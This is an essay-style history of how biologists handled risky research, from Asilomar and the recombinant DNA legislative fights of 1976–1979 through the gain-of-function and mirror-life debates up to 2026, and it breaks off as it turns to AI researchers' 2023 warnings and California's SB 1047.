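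In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought about 300 people from six continents back to Asilomar for a meeting called "The Spirit of Asilomar". Campos's welcome address, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, described three competing memories of 1975: as a model of responsible self-governance, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elitist gathering that shut others out. The new meeting included artists, journalists and campaigners, and took up biological weapons, which the 1975 conference had excluded. Imperiale, who attended, had come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones to decide how science proceeds. Kosmehl (2025), a campaigner with the group Save Our Seeds, attended on a grant as one of 50 invited "Next Generation Leaders", though the introduction to her article describes the event as "exclusive".

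## Biologists against a recombinant DNA law, 1976–1979

In 1974 Berg, Cohen, Watson and eight other biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain recombinant DNA experiments. By the autumn of 1977 Berg, Cohen and Watson all opposed the bills Congress was considering to regulate this research. This is the clearest case of scientists raising an alarm and then resisting a law. But in the spring of 1977 many biologists had asked Congress for a law, because they hoped it would stop towns and cities from writing their own rules.

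### The Cambridge hearings

The best-known local fight took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In February 1976, according to Scheffler's *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), Harvard placed a classified notice in a newspaper saying it wanted to renovate some laboratory space. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, although Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory, with the second-highest level of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists thought the plan was unsafe, and in June a local paper put the dispute on its cover.

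Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. He enjoyed fighting Harvard, and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to solve a parking problem. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a film of the hearings, he tells the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not know their abbreviations. GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) recounts that he had also been talking about Frankenstein, and complained that people took this for a joke. His main question, a good one, was whether it would be safer to do these experiments in a P4 laboratory in an empty part of the country than in a P3 laboratory in a crowded city.

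On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, though Scheffler says it covered all recombinant DNA work. The council set up a review board of residents, including physicians, clerical workers, a former mayor and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours. The board unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's.

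Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a total ban, which failed. Vellucci then voted with the rest of the council, 9–0, for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

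The ordinance also prohibited any experiment for which NIH required stricter containment than P3 with EK2, the intermediate grade of weakened bacteria. Biologists could still put random fragments of hen DNA into bacteria, but not fragments of monkey DNA. Every P3 experiment had to use at least EK2 bacteria, and laboratories had to try to monitor whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' guts.

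A panel of mostly non-specialists had therefore proposed rules quite close to the biologists' own, after hearing far more evidence than most legislatures would. The biologists were still unhappy. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT's provost that the city prohibited work that NIH allowed: "We need to be cloning now." Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or leave town. The city's health commissioner had little sympathy, and wrote that if researchers lacked safe enough organisms, that seemed like "a motivation to create them".

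### The bills in Congress

NIH could cut off grants, but it had no such power over companies, and other federal laws left large gaps. Environmental Law Reporter's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1977) explains that the workplace safety law did not cover state employers or self-employed researchers, while the toxic chemicals law exempted substances made for scientific experiments. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), NIH's parent department, could issue regulations to stop the spread of disease. But to use that power widely, it had to conclude that recombinant organisms might make people ill, and biologists disagreed about that.

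On 1 April 1977 Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the Carter administration's bill, though he was already dissatisfied with it. HEW's patent counsel sent the text to universities with his *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements*. Kennedy suggested a commission, most of whose members would not be involved in biomedical research, and by July his committee had rewritten the bill around a commission. The committee argued that HEW was the wrong regulator because NIH paid for much of the research, according to Fields's August news report, *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. In the House of Representatives, Paul Rogers of Florida led work on a bill that kept HEW in charge.

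| | Administration bill, April 1977 | Kennedy's version, July 1977 | Rogers's House bills, 1977–1978 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who would be in charge | HEW, which would license laboratories and register projects | An 11-member commission, with six non-biologists, which would license laboratories | HEW, with much of the authority left to local biohazard committees |
| Penalties | Up to $5,000 per violation; up to a year in prison for a deliberate one | Fines as well as loss of the licence | In the 1978 version, loss of HEW grants, a $5,000 fine or a court injunction |
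| State and local rules | Allowed only if HEW found them at least as strict as its own | More room for local rules, as Lederberg understood an April draft | Allowed only if stricter and necessary to protect health or the environment |
| Companies | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Another pair of bills would have made laboratories pay for any injury they caused, even if they had been careful. The bills would also have denied patents to anyone who broke the guidelines or would not fully disclose the work.

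The argument over the bills was about who could change the safety rules, who could punish a violation and whether a city council could add to the rules. The rules themselves were hardly in dispute. Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the House bill, wrote in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo on the 1978 version, that nobody had ever proposed standards other than the NIH guidelines. All the bills would have required university biologists to take roughly the precautions they were already taking.

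### The campaign against Kennedy's bill

Joshua Lederberg had worried at Asilomar that the scientists' recommendations might turn into legislation, but at first he was still willing to consider a law. On 8 April Lederberg (1977) wrote to Kennedy that if every locality reopened the debate, investigators "will have no way of knowing what they must do" to comply. He suggested that federal law should govern dangers to the whole nation, while local law dealt with special burdens on a laboratory's neighbours. His tone was harsher by June, when Lederberg (1977) warned two senators in a letter that the efforts in Congress endangered scientific freedom.

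The same month, 137 participants in a Gordon Conference signed a letter to Congress strongly opposing the Kennedy bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article hostile to the bill. Scientists at a 1973 meeting in the same series had warned about the risks of recombinant DNA.

Harlyn Halvorson, who had just finished a term as president of the American Society for Microbiology, organised what he called "an amazing coalition". More than two dozen scientific groups, with about half a million members between them, agreed on principles for a law. According to Fields, they objected that Kennedy's version would create a needless bureaucracy, with 50 inspectors, and that its penalties were too severe. Some scientists feared that officials would later extend it to other kinds of genetics, which the committee's staff denied. They also objected that it gave too much control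 to non-biologists, both on the commission and on the local committees that would approve each experiment.

Halvorson thought Rogers's bill mostly acceptable because it would let HEW change the standards as knowledge improved and give researchers a substantial share of the seats on local committees. The need to change standards is a strong argument, since nobody knew in 1977 which precautions would turn out to be pointless. But Kennedy's commission could also have set and revised standards, though it would have taken away the biologists' majority.

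Universities lobbied hard for federal rules to override local ones, while environmental groups lobbied against the override. The scientists irritated Zimmerman, who attributed most outside objections to a poor understanding of administrative law. He may have been right about some details, but biologists could see without knowing administrative law that six of the 11 commissioners would come from outside their field.

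New York's legislature passed its own restrictive bill. Norton Zinder, a Rockefeller University biologist who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied furiously against it with other scientists, and Governor Hugh Carey vetoed it that summer as a restriction of academic freedom, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*.

Opponents also feared that strict rules would drive research abroad, and some of it did move. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory, because he expected Cambridge's rules to delay him. Thomas Maniatis, also at Harvard, went to Cold Spring Harbor in New York to work under tighter containment. Moving took time and trouble, but both men went to places equipped for more dangerous work. Their moves are evidence that regulation burdened researchers,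 but not that it pushed the risk towards careless laboratories.

### What changed the estimates of risk

Biologists said they opposed the bills partly because the danger now looked much smaller. Some of their evidence came before the lobbying, but some came afterwards.

Biologists already knew in 1975 that K12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, survives poorly in the human gut. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had been among the most cautious biologists in the field in 1974 and had since led the work on a deliberately weakened version of K12. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson, the director of NIH, that putting foreign DNA into these bacteria posed almost no danger to anyone, except perhaps a very careless laboratory worker. To cause an epidemic, a harmless bacterium would have to acquire at once the abilities to settle in the gut, resist the body's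 defences, do damage and spread to other people.

This was a good argument, and Curtiss had no record of playing down the risk. But it was mostly a reassessment of what biologists could already have worked out, and it applied to K12, not to every organism that somebody might later want to use. The timing looks suspicious because Curtiss wrote in the month that Kennedy introduced his bill, but he had spent the previous two years trying to weaken K12 and had learned a great deal about how weak it already was.

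About 50 scientists, many of them specialists in infectious disease, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, on 20 and 21 June. They discussed experiments in which researchers had inserted genes from dysentery-causing bacteria into K12 and still failed to make it cause disease. In July the chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported to NIH that the participants unanimously agreed that inserting DNA could not turn K12 into an epidemic pathogen.

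The Falmouth meeting brought in the expertise that Ephraim Anderson had found lacking at Asilomar, so it is more persuasive than another meeting of molecular biologists would have been. But its conclusion was only about epidemics. A bacterium could still harm the person who swallowed it without spreading to anyone else, or pass its plasmid to a hardier strain. Some participants complained that Gorbach's summary gave too little attention to these possibilities.

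In September Stanley Cohen sent NIH unpublished results from experiments with his colleague Shing Chang. They had shown that the enzyme EcoRI could cut DNA inside living bacteria, and that the cells could then join the pieces, including pieces of mouse DNA. Cohen argued that biologists were only copying something that happened in nature. His letter circulated in Congress before he and Chang published the results in November.

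The experiment showed that such recombination was possible, but not how often it happens outside a laboratory. Chang and Cohen had chemically treated the bacteria to take up DNA, supplied the DNA and then selected the rare cells that had joined it. The result was a fair answer to people who thought that biologists were crossing a barrier that nature never crosses. It did little to address worries about a particular toxin gene, because even if nature produces the same combinations, they could still be very dangerous, as some natural organisms are.

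NIH scientists ran the most direct test by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K12 and exposing mice to the bacteria. This was close to the experiment that Berg had given up in 1971. The results, published in 1979, were largely reassuring, because mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected. Researchers could infect mice by injecting some constructs that carried two linked copies of the viral DNA, although much less efficiently than with the virus itself. Critics replied that this was a new route of infection.

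Basic research gave biologists another reason for confidence in 1977, when they discovered that non-coding stretches called introns interrupt many genes of higher organisms. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove introns, so a random piece of animal DNA would be unlikely to make a working protein in *E. coli*.

When the 137 scientists signed their letter in June, they had Curtiss's argument, the earlier studies of K12 and about four years of work without a known accident. They did not yet have Gorbach's report, Cohen's results or the polyoma experiments. The lack of known accidents was weaker evidence of safety than it sounded, because a thousand independent experiments could pass without harm even if each had a 0.3% chance of causing it, and a cancer might take years to appear.

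### Evidence or interest

Baskin and colleagues defend the biologists, who they say were genuinely concerned about public health and open to outsiders in a way scientists have never been since. On this view, the biologists paused because they knew little about the risks, then relaxed as they learned more. A biologist who came to think a catastrophe less likely could reasonably stop supporting a law. The Congressional Research Service noted that by 1982 many people thought the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, and none of the feared disasters has happened since.

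Susan Wright, the historian who has studied the episode most closely, disagrees. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* (2016), she argues that social interests, notably those of national governments, settled the issue, and that the technical problems were never resolved. Her book *Molecular Politics* puts "new evidence" in quotation marks and describes biomedical research as an "affected industry" that lobbied like any other.

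Both accounts fit part of the record. Curtiss and Berg changed their minds as they learned more about K12. Watson doesn't fit that pattern, because at Asilomar, before Falmouth or any federal bill, he already wanted to end the pause, and he campaigned against all legislation from 1975 onwards, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. An article in *Distillations* quotes him calling the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Cohen had voted against the Asilomar statement, so he hardly changed his mind either.

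A lower estimate of risk also cannot explain everything the biologists asked for. It could explain why they wanted fewer rules, but not why they wanted HEW rather than an independent commission, or biologists rather than physicians and physicists, to apply them. Fredrickson, who as director of NIH was in a good position to know, called the shared belief in scientists' autonomy and right to regulate themselves the "central dramatic theme" of the controversy. Berg objected partly to the process itself. He told a senator in 1977 that the exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for him and many colleagues, and he barely had time left for research.

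### What the companies wanted

Herbert Boyer and an investor founded Genentech in April 1976 to make medicines with recombinant DNA. Cohen was advising another young company, Cetus, while he opposed legislation. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* shows that the race for a profitable product also weakened compliance with the guidelines. Early in 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. His group discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the bacteria for a time before destroying them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that among the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

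This strengthened the case for a law with penalties, and it gave some biologists a financial reason to oppose one. But money is a poor explanation of the campaign as a whole. Most of the half a million people in Halvorson's coalition had no stake in a biotechnology company, and established drug firms were calmer about regulation than universities. According to a trade report enclosed with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), these firms claimed to follow the guidelines voluntarily and thought they could meet federal laws better than other laboratories could. Their more specific worry was secrecy, and Latker warned that the administration's bill would make companies and universities register research plans without clearly protecting those plans from disclosure.

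Genentech avoided the strictest rules by using an artificial gene. Copying the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, but the guidelines treated an artificial gene as less hazardous because it contained no unknown fragments, so Boyer arranged for chemists to build one. By September 1978 the company had used this method to make human insulin in bacteria.

Companies that needed permanent buildings came to value local regulation. Biogen considered several places near Boston in 1980 and chose Cambridge, although it had some of the strictest rules in the country. Its executives reasoned that "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns were unpredictable. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, which was discovered only when Biogen applied. The company helped to write a new one and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. It refused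 only to seek a new permit every year, because it did not want to build a plant that the city could then close. Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA, and gave up when officials there seemed ready to ban the work.

Scheffler uses these cases to argue that regulation helped the industry grow around Boston. The cases are good evidence that companies wanted certainty more than leniency, although Biogen also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. Companies in California mostly looked for places with looser rules. The university biologists of 1977 had also asked for one predictable set of rules, but from a department that already funded and listened to them.

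### No federal law

Kennedy put off action on his bill in September 1977. The biologists' campaign was one of several reasons that Congress never passed a law. Zimmerman blamed the many amendments about minor procedures, and Xconomy's account also cites a feud between two House chairmen. Early in 1978 Rogers and his allies tried again with a simpler bill, which would have applied the NIH guidelines to everyone for two years while a commission studied what to do next. Fredrickson personally called it the most promising solution yet.

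That March, a House committee approved a bill with a clause limiting local rules, as Chira reported in *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*, but the bill never became law. HEW could have tried to enforce the guidelines under its existing powers over infectious disease. Environmentalists had proposed this in 1976, and by late 1977 some of the biologists who had called for the 1974 pause were considering it too. Officials decided that it would work legally but would set a bad precedent for regulating other research.

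NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and continued to loosen them, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research, according to Grace. A company that took no federal money could still ignore them unless it operated in a place like Cambridge.

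## Experiments on dangerous viruses and mirror life since 2011

Biologists in the 1970s worried that a harmless gut bacterium might become dangerous by accident. In 2011 two groups of virologists deliberately made an already dangerous influenza virus better at spreading between mammals. Biologists have disagreed ever since about whether anyone should do such experiments and who should decide. They came much closer to agreement over mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such organisms, asked for rules and laws to stop anyone from doing it.

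### What the virus experiments are for

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) defines gain of function as any genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Most of this research causes no alarm, and the dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species.

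Researchers do these experiments to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and other countermeasures, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. For instance, if virologists know which changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, health officials can look for those changes in infected poultry. Critics reply that a natural virus might acquire that ability through different changes, and that safer experiments could answer many of the same questions.

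Critics mainly fear an accident. A laboratory worker who catches anthrax is in serious danger, but she won't start an epidemic, because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. A worker who catches a new and highly transmissible influenza virus could infect her family before she knows she is ill. Critics also fear that somebody could use a published method to cause harm.

### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

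By 2011, the bird influenza H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a virus based on H5N1 that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. NIH helped pay for both projects.

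In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the groups' general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not compel anyone, but the journals held the papers back while the argument went on.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals, though they would keep studying the strains that arose in nature. They wanted time to explain the benefits of the work, and to let governments and other organisations discuss what to do about it.

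The board had expected officials to pass the missing details privately to scientists who needed them, but the government found no workable way to do this. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Unlike the American board, the Dutch government had a veto, under an export law, and it had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed a licence to send his manuscript abroad. He objected, but he applied for one and got it.

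The pause outlasted the publication dispute by seven months. Forty researchers ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, about six times as long as they had planned. A month later the American government released new rules for work on H5N1 and other dangerous agents (Yandell, *Regulating Dangerous Research*).

This is a weaker example of the preference gap than it looks, because the researchers who paused their work said it was important and that they could do it safely. They stopped mainly because other people were frightened. They also did not defy governments. In the letter that ended the pause, they told researchers in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

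### Two statements in one month

In the summer of 2014, three accidents at American government laboratories came to light. Dozens of workers might have been exposed to live anthrax, another laboratory had sent out a mild influenza virus contaminated with H5N1, and somebody found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus.

Eighteen people, most of them scientists, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 14 July and issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group. More than 200 others later signed it. Two weeks after the meeting, a rival group, Scientists for Science, published a reply, which Fouchier and Kawaoka supported.

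| | Cambridge Working Group | Scientists for Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk | Even the best laboratories have accidents, and one involving a new pandemic virus could be impossible to control | Trained people in secure laboratories can do the work safely |
| Benefit | Expected benefits should outweigh the risks, and safer methods should come first where possible | The work is essential, and its benefits are often unexpected, so nobody can weigh them accurately in advance |
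| What to do | Curtail the experiments until there is a credible, quantitative assessment | Make laboratories safer, and do not limit the types of experiment |
| Who should decide | Start with a modern version of the Asilomar process | Extensive regulations already exist; experts should meet to discuss the rest |

The labels of regulation and self-governance do not fit these two groups very well. Those who wanted to stop the experiments proposed to begin with something like Asilomar, which scientists ran themselves. Those who wanted to continue pointed out that dangerous pathogens, unlike recombinant DNA in 1975, were already subject to a good deal of law.

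Much of the disagreement was about p, the chance of catastrophe. In December 2014 Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a physician, both founders of the Cambridge group, published an estimate in the journal *mBio*. American records implied about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of work in a high-containment laboratory. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible influenza virus would lead to a pandemic at between 5% and 60%. This gives a range for one laboratory working for one year:

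0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

Multiplying the estimated chance that a laboratory would start a pandemic by the number of people the pandemic might kill gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

Fouchier replied in the same journal that, with his laboratory's precautions, such a pandemic should happen less than once in 33 billion years, so the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of more than three million.

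Fouchier had a fair point that the general accident rate might not apply to a laboratory with extra safeguards. But his figure is very hard to believe. He multiplied the protection that each safeguard is supposed to give, which works only if the safeguards fail independently. One careless employee can defeat several at once. Even if Lipsitch and Inglesby overestimated the accident rate by a factor of 100, the expected death toll would be between 20 and 14,000 a year.

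Few of the Cambridge group's founders did experiments of this kind, while Scientists for Science included the best-known people who did. Self-interest could explain this pattern, but so could virologists' greater knowledge of their own precautions. It could also arise because people who think a kind of research is too risky tend to avoid it. Biologists as a group had no single preference about binding control, and those most worried were mostly asking for limits on other people's experiments.

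### American rules from 2014 to 2025

In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. It asked everyone else doing such work, including privately funded researchers, to pause voluntarily. The order at first affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them.

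The funding pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework for research on enhanced versions of possible pandemic pathogens. A department panel would weigh the risks and benefits of proposals that the department's funding agencies referred to it. According to Reason (2025), the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let nearly all of them go ahead unchanged. Perhaps few proposals were dangerous enough to refer. But NIH was choosing which proposals to refer from among those it might want to fund. Senator Kennedy's committee had complained about this conflict of interest in 1977.

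The framework also did not cover privately funded work. In 2022 researchers at Boston University described a laboratory-made hybrid of two coronavirus strains. The hybrid killed most of the mice infected with it, though fewer than the original strain did. NIH asked why nobody had told it about the experiments. The university answered that it had paid for them itself and so had no duty to report them.

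In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a new policy, due to take effect a year later. It covered more kinds of experiment than before but was narrower than an earlier proposal, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The American Society for Microbiology, whose former president had organised the coalition against Kennedy's bill, had warned in 2023 that "overly rigid standards" would slow the response to new diseases. Some researchers wanted to go much further and have an independent agency decide on risky experiments, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus. One group of experts thought it the clearest set of rules in the world for such research but asked Congress to extend it to work the government did not fund, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

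Reason reports that the Trump administration suspended the policy in January 2025. On 5 May, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function research" until the new policy was in place.

Some researchers who had long wanted tighter control, including Lipsitch, welcomed the order, but several experts thought its wording was vague enough to cover low-risk work. The agencies then stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. Tuberculosis is serious, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, which makes it an unlikely source of the next pandemic.

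In July 2025, the American Society for Microbiology wrote to the director of NIH on behalf of 40 organisations (ASM, 2025). The organisations complained that NIH had halted tuberculosis experiments that laboratories had performed safely for more than 40 years, and reported that officials disagreed among themselves about what the order meant. They accepted that somebody has to manage the risks, but said that existing reviews already did so.

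### The policy of July 2026

The replacement came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late. Earlier rules had concentrated on lists of pathogens. The new policy covers any biological agent and lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it to resist treatment or recreating an extinct one. The government will not fund research that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could also do serious damage to society. A new review body must first look at any research that "could potentially" produce one of them.

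A scientist must decide which description fits before she applies for a grant. If she fails to recognise and report that a project has become dangerous, she can lose her funding and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Most university laboratories would close under such a ban. The review body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work raises no concern.

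ASM (2026) said the next day that it supported robust oversight but found the line between the banned and the reviewable categories ambiguous. Even people who want a law in this field can have good reasons to dislike this policy. Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter control for more than a decade, told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that it could turn out either too permissive or too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease.

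The reach of the policy depends on who pays and where the work happens.

| Who does the experiment | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| A laboratory with a federal grant for the work | A ban on dangerous experiments, and review of potentially dangerous ones |
| A privately funded project at a university that takes federal life-science money | The university must look for such work and report it to the government every year, but is only encouraged to stop it |
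| A company with no federal money | Encouragement to adopt equivalent oversight |
| Anyone who holds a pathogen on the federal select agent list | The Federal Select Agent Program's legal controls, as before |

The second row would have covered the Boston University experiments. They would have had to appear in an annual report, but private funders could still have paid for them. The US Government has set up a group of officials to consider further rules for private research, including legislation.

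Much of the policy still depended on later decisions. Funding agencies had 90 days to set up the review body. One passage gave them 120 days (until mid-November 2026) to issue detailed guidance, while another gave them 180 days (until mid-January 2027). The suspensions of 2025 remain in force until both the guidance and the review body exist, as NIH told researchers to expect in *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In September, biosafety specialists David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz were asking colleagues to help draft suggestions for the guidance, according to the Pandora Report (2026).

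The United States changed its rules for these experiments five times in 12 years without passing a law to control them, and each president could undo what the last one had done. This record partly supports scientists who distrust regulators. But the rules were funding conditions, which an administration can write and withdraw by itself. A statute would have been harder to pass and to suspend.

### The case against mirror life

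Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life makes its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" building blocks. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to flip all the molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one in a laboratory. Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that this is 10 to 30 years away.

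*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the danger of mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by shape, much as a glove fits only one hand, so a mirror bacterium might multiply inside a person, an animal or a plant with little resistance. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It would have trouble using some foods, but common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and their mirror versions could too.

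"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", a 2024 paper in Science, could not rule out lethal infections from mirror bacteria across a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the scientists who wrote it had begun as sceptics. The analysis is uncertain because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one.

At Asilomar in 1975, weakened bacteria were a large part of the solution. Adamala and colleagues rejected the same idea for mirror bacteria. Biologists could make a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, but somebody else could then fairly easily engineer the dependence away. The group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms, even weakened ones, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would be safe.

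They asked for several layers of control:

- funders should refuse to support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and such work should not be permitted;
- nobody should make a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins;
- governments should consider monitoring purchases of the chemical building blocks, and passing further regulations and laws.

They wanted no new limits on separate mirror molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce.

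Scientists were unusually united in their response. After the anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all work towards it had stopped, but that "scientific self-restraint is not enough". John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the warning, said that pretty much everyone agreed mirror life was "a very, very bad idea" (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

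Several American funders have said they will not pay for such work, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which are meant to lead to stronger government action rather than pre-empt it.

Governments have done less. The American policy of July 2026 counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so it cannot receive federal funding, though private funding is still allowed. The select agent list doesn't cover mirror organisms because it names pathogens that already exist. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life as of September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the research at this stage. Officials and scientists discussed policy again at a conference in Singapore that month.

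### Whether restraint is easier early

Mirror life suggests that scientists find it easier to give up dangerous work before their careers depend on it. Nobody sold a product made with mirror bacteria, and only a few researchers had aimed to build them. Some scientists still gave up work that mattered to them. In 2019 the National Science Foundation had awarded three million dollars to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, biochemists who had hoped to help create mirrored life, both signed the warning. By contrast, the influenza researchers of 2012 had whole laboratories devoted to their subject, and they never offered more than a pause.

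But the two cases also differ in the size of the danger and the value of the work. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria could harm much of life on Earth, and that chemists can get most of the benefits by making mirror molecules in other ways. In the earlier inequality, L is enormous and C is close to zero, so a law is worth having as long as it removes more risk than it adds. Someone with a career at stake might reach the same conclusion. By contrast, stopping influenza experiments could mean losing some knowledge about pandemics, and the rules meant to stop them have already delayed research on tuberculosis.

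Scientists who act early may not keep supporting control. Biologists also paused recombinant DNA work early, but three years later some of them were fighting a law because the research had proved valuable and, in their view, much safer than they had feared.

The agreement on mirror life may also be less complete than it seems. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell, and that a scientist might still try if she rejected the warnings or thought she could control the risks. They want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying, and to work with China on shared restraint. A rival who succeeded would endanger himself as much as anyone else, so getting there first offers much less advantage than it did with the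 atomic bomb.

Scientists may face a harder choice over synthetic cells, which biologists assemble from non-living parts. Once somebody can build an ordinary bacterium this way, the same method should work with mirror-image parts. A team at the University of Minnesota, where Adamala works, has already used non-living chemicals to build a cell that can grow and reproduce, according to the Pandora Report. In 2024 Adamala and colleagues argued that much of this research is very valuable and should continue. Many more careers depend on it than ever depended on mirror bacteria, and some of the people who signed the warning would lose a great deal if it were restricted.

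## AI scientists divided over California's SB 1047 and later laws

The opponents of mirror life asked for laws before anyone had a product that laws could threaten, but the AI researchers who issued two public warnings in 2023 were worried about the successors of systems that companies were already selling. In March of that year, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, signed the letter, according to his institute Mila's announcement, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. No major laboratory publicly agreed to the pause.

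The second warning, in May, was a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, according to CIO Dive. The organisers wanted only to "open up discussion", according to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Signing did not commit anyone to supporting a law, so people who wanted a licence for every large model and people who wanted voluntary rules could both sign.

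### What SB 1047 would have required

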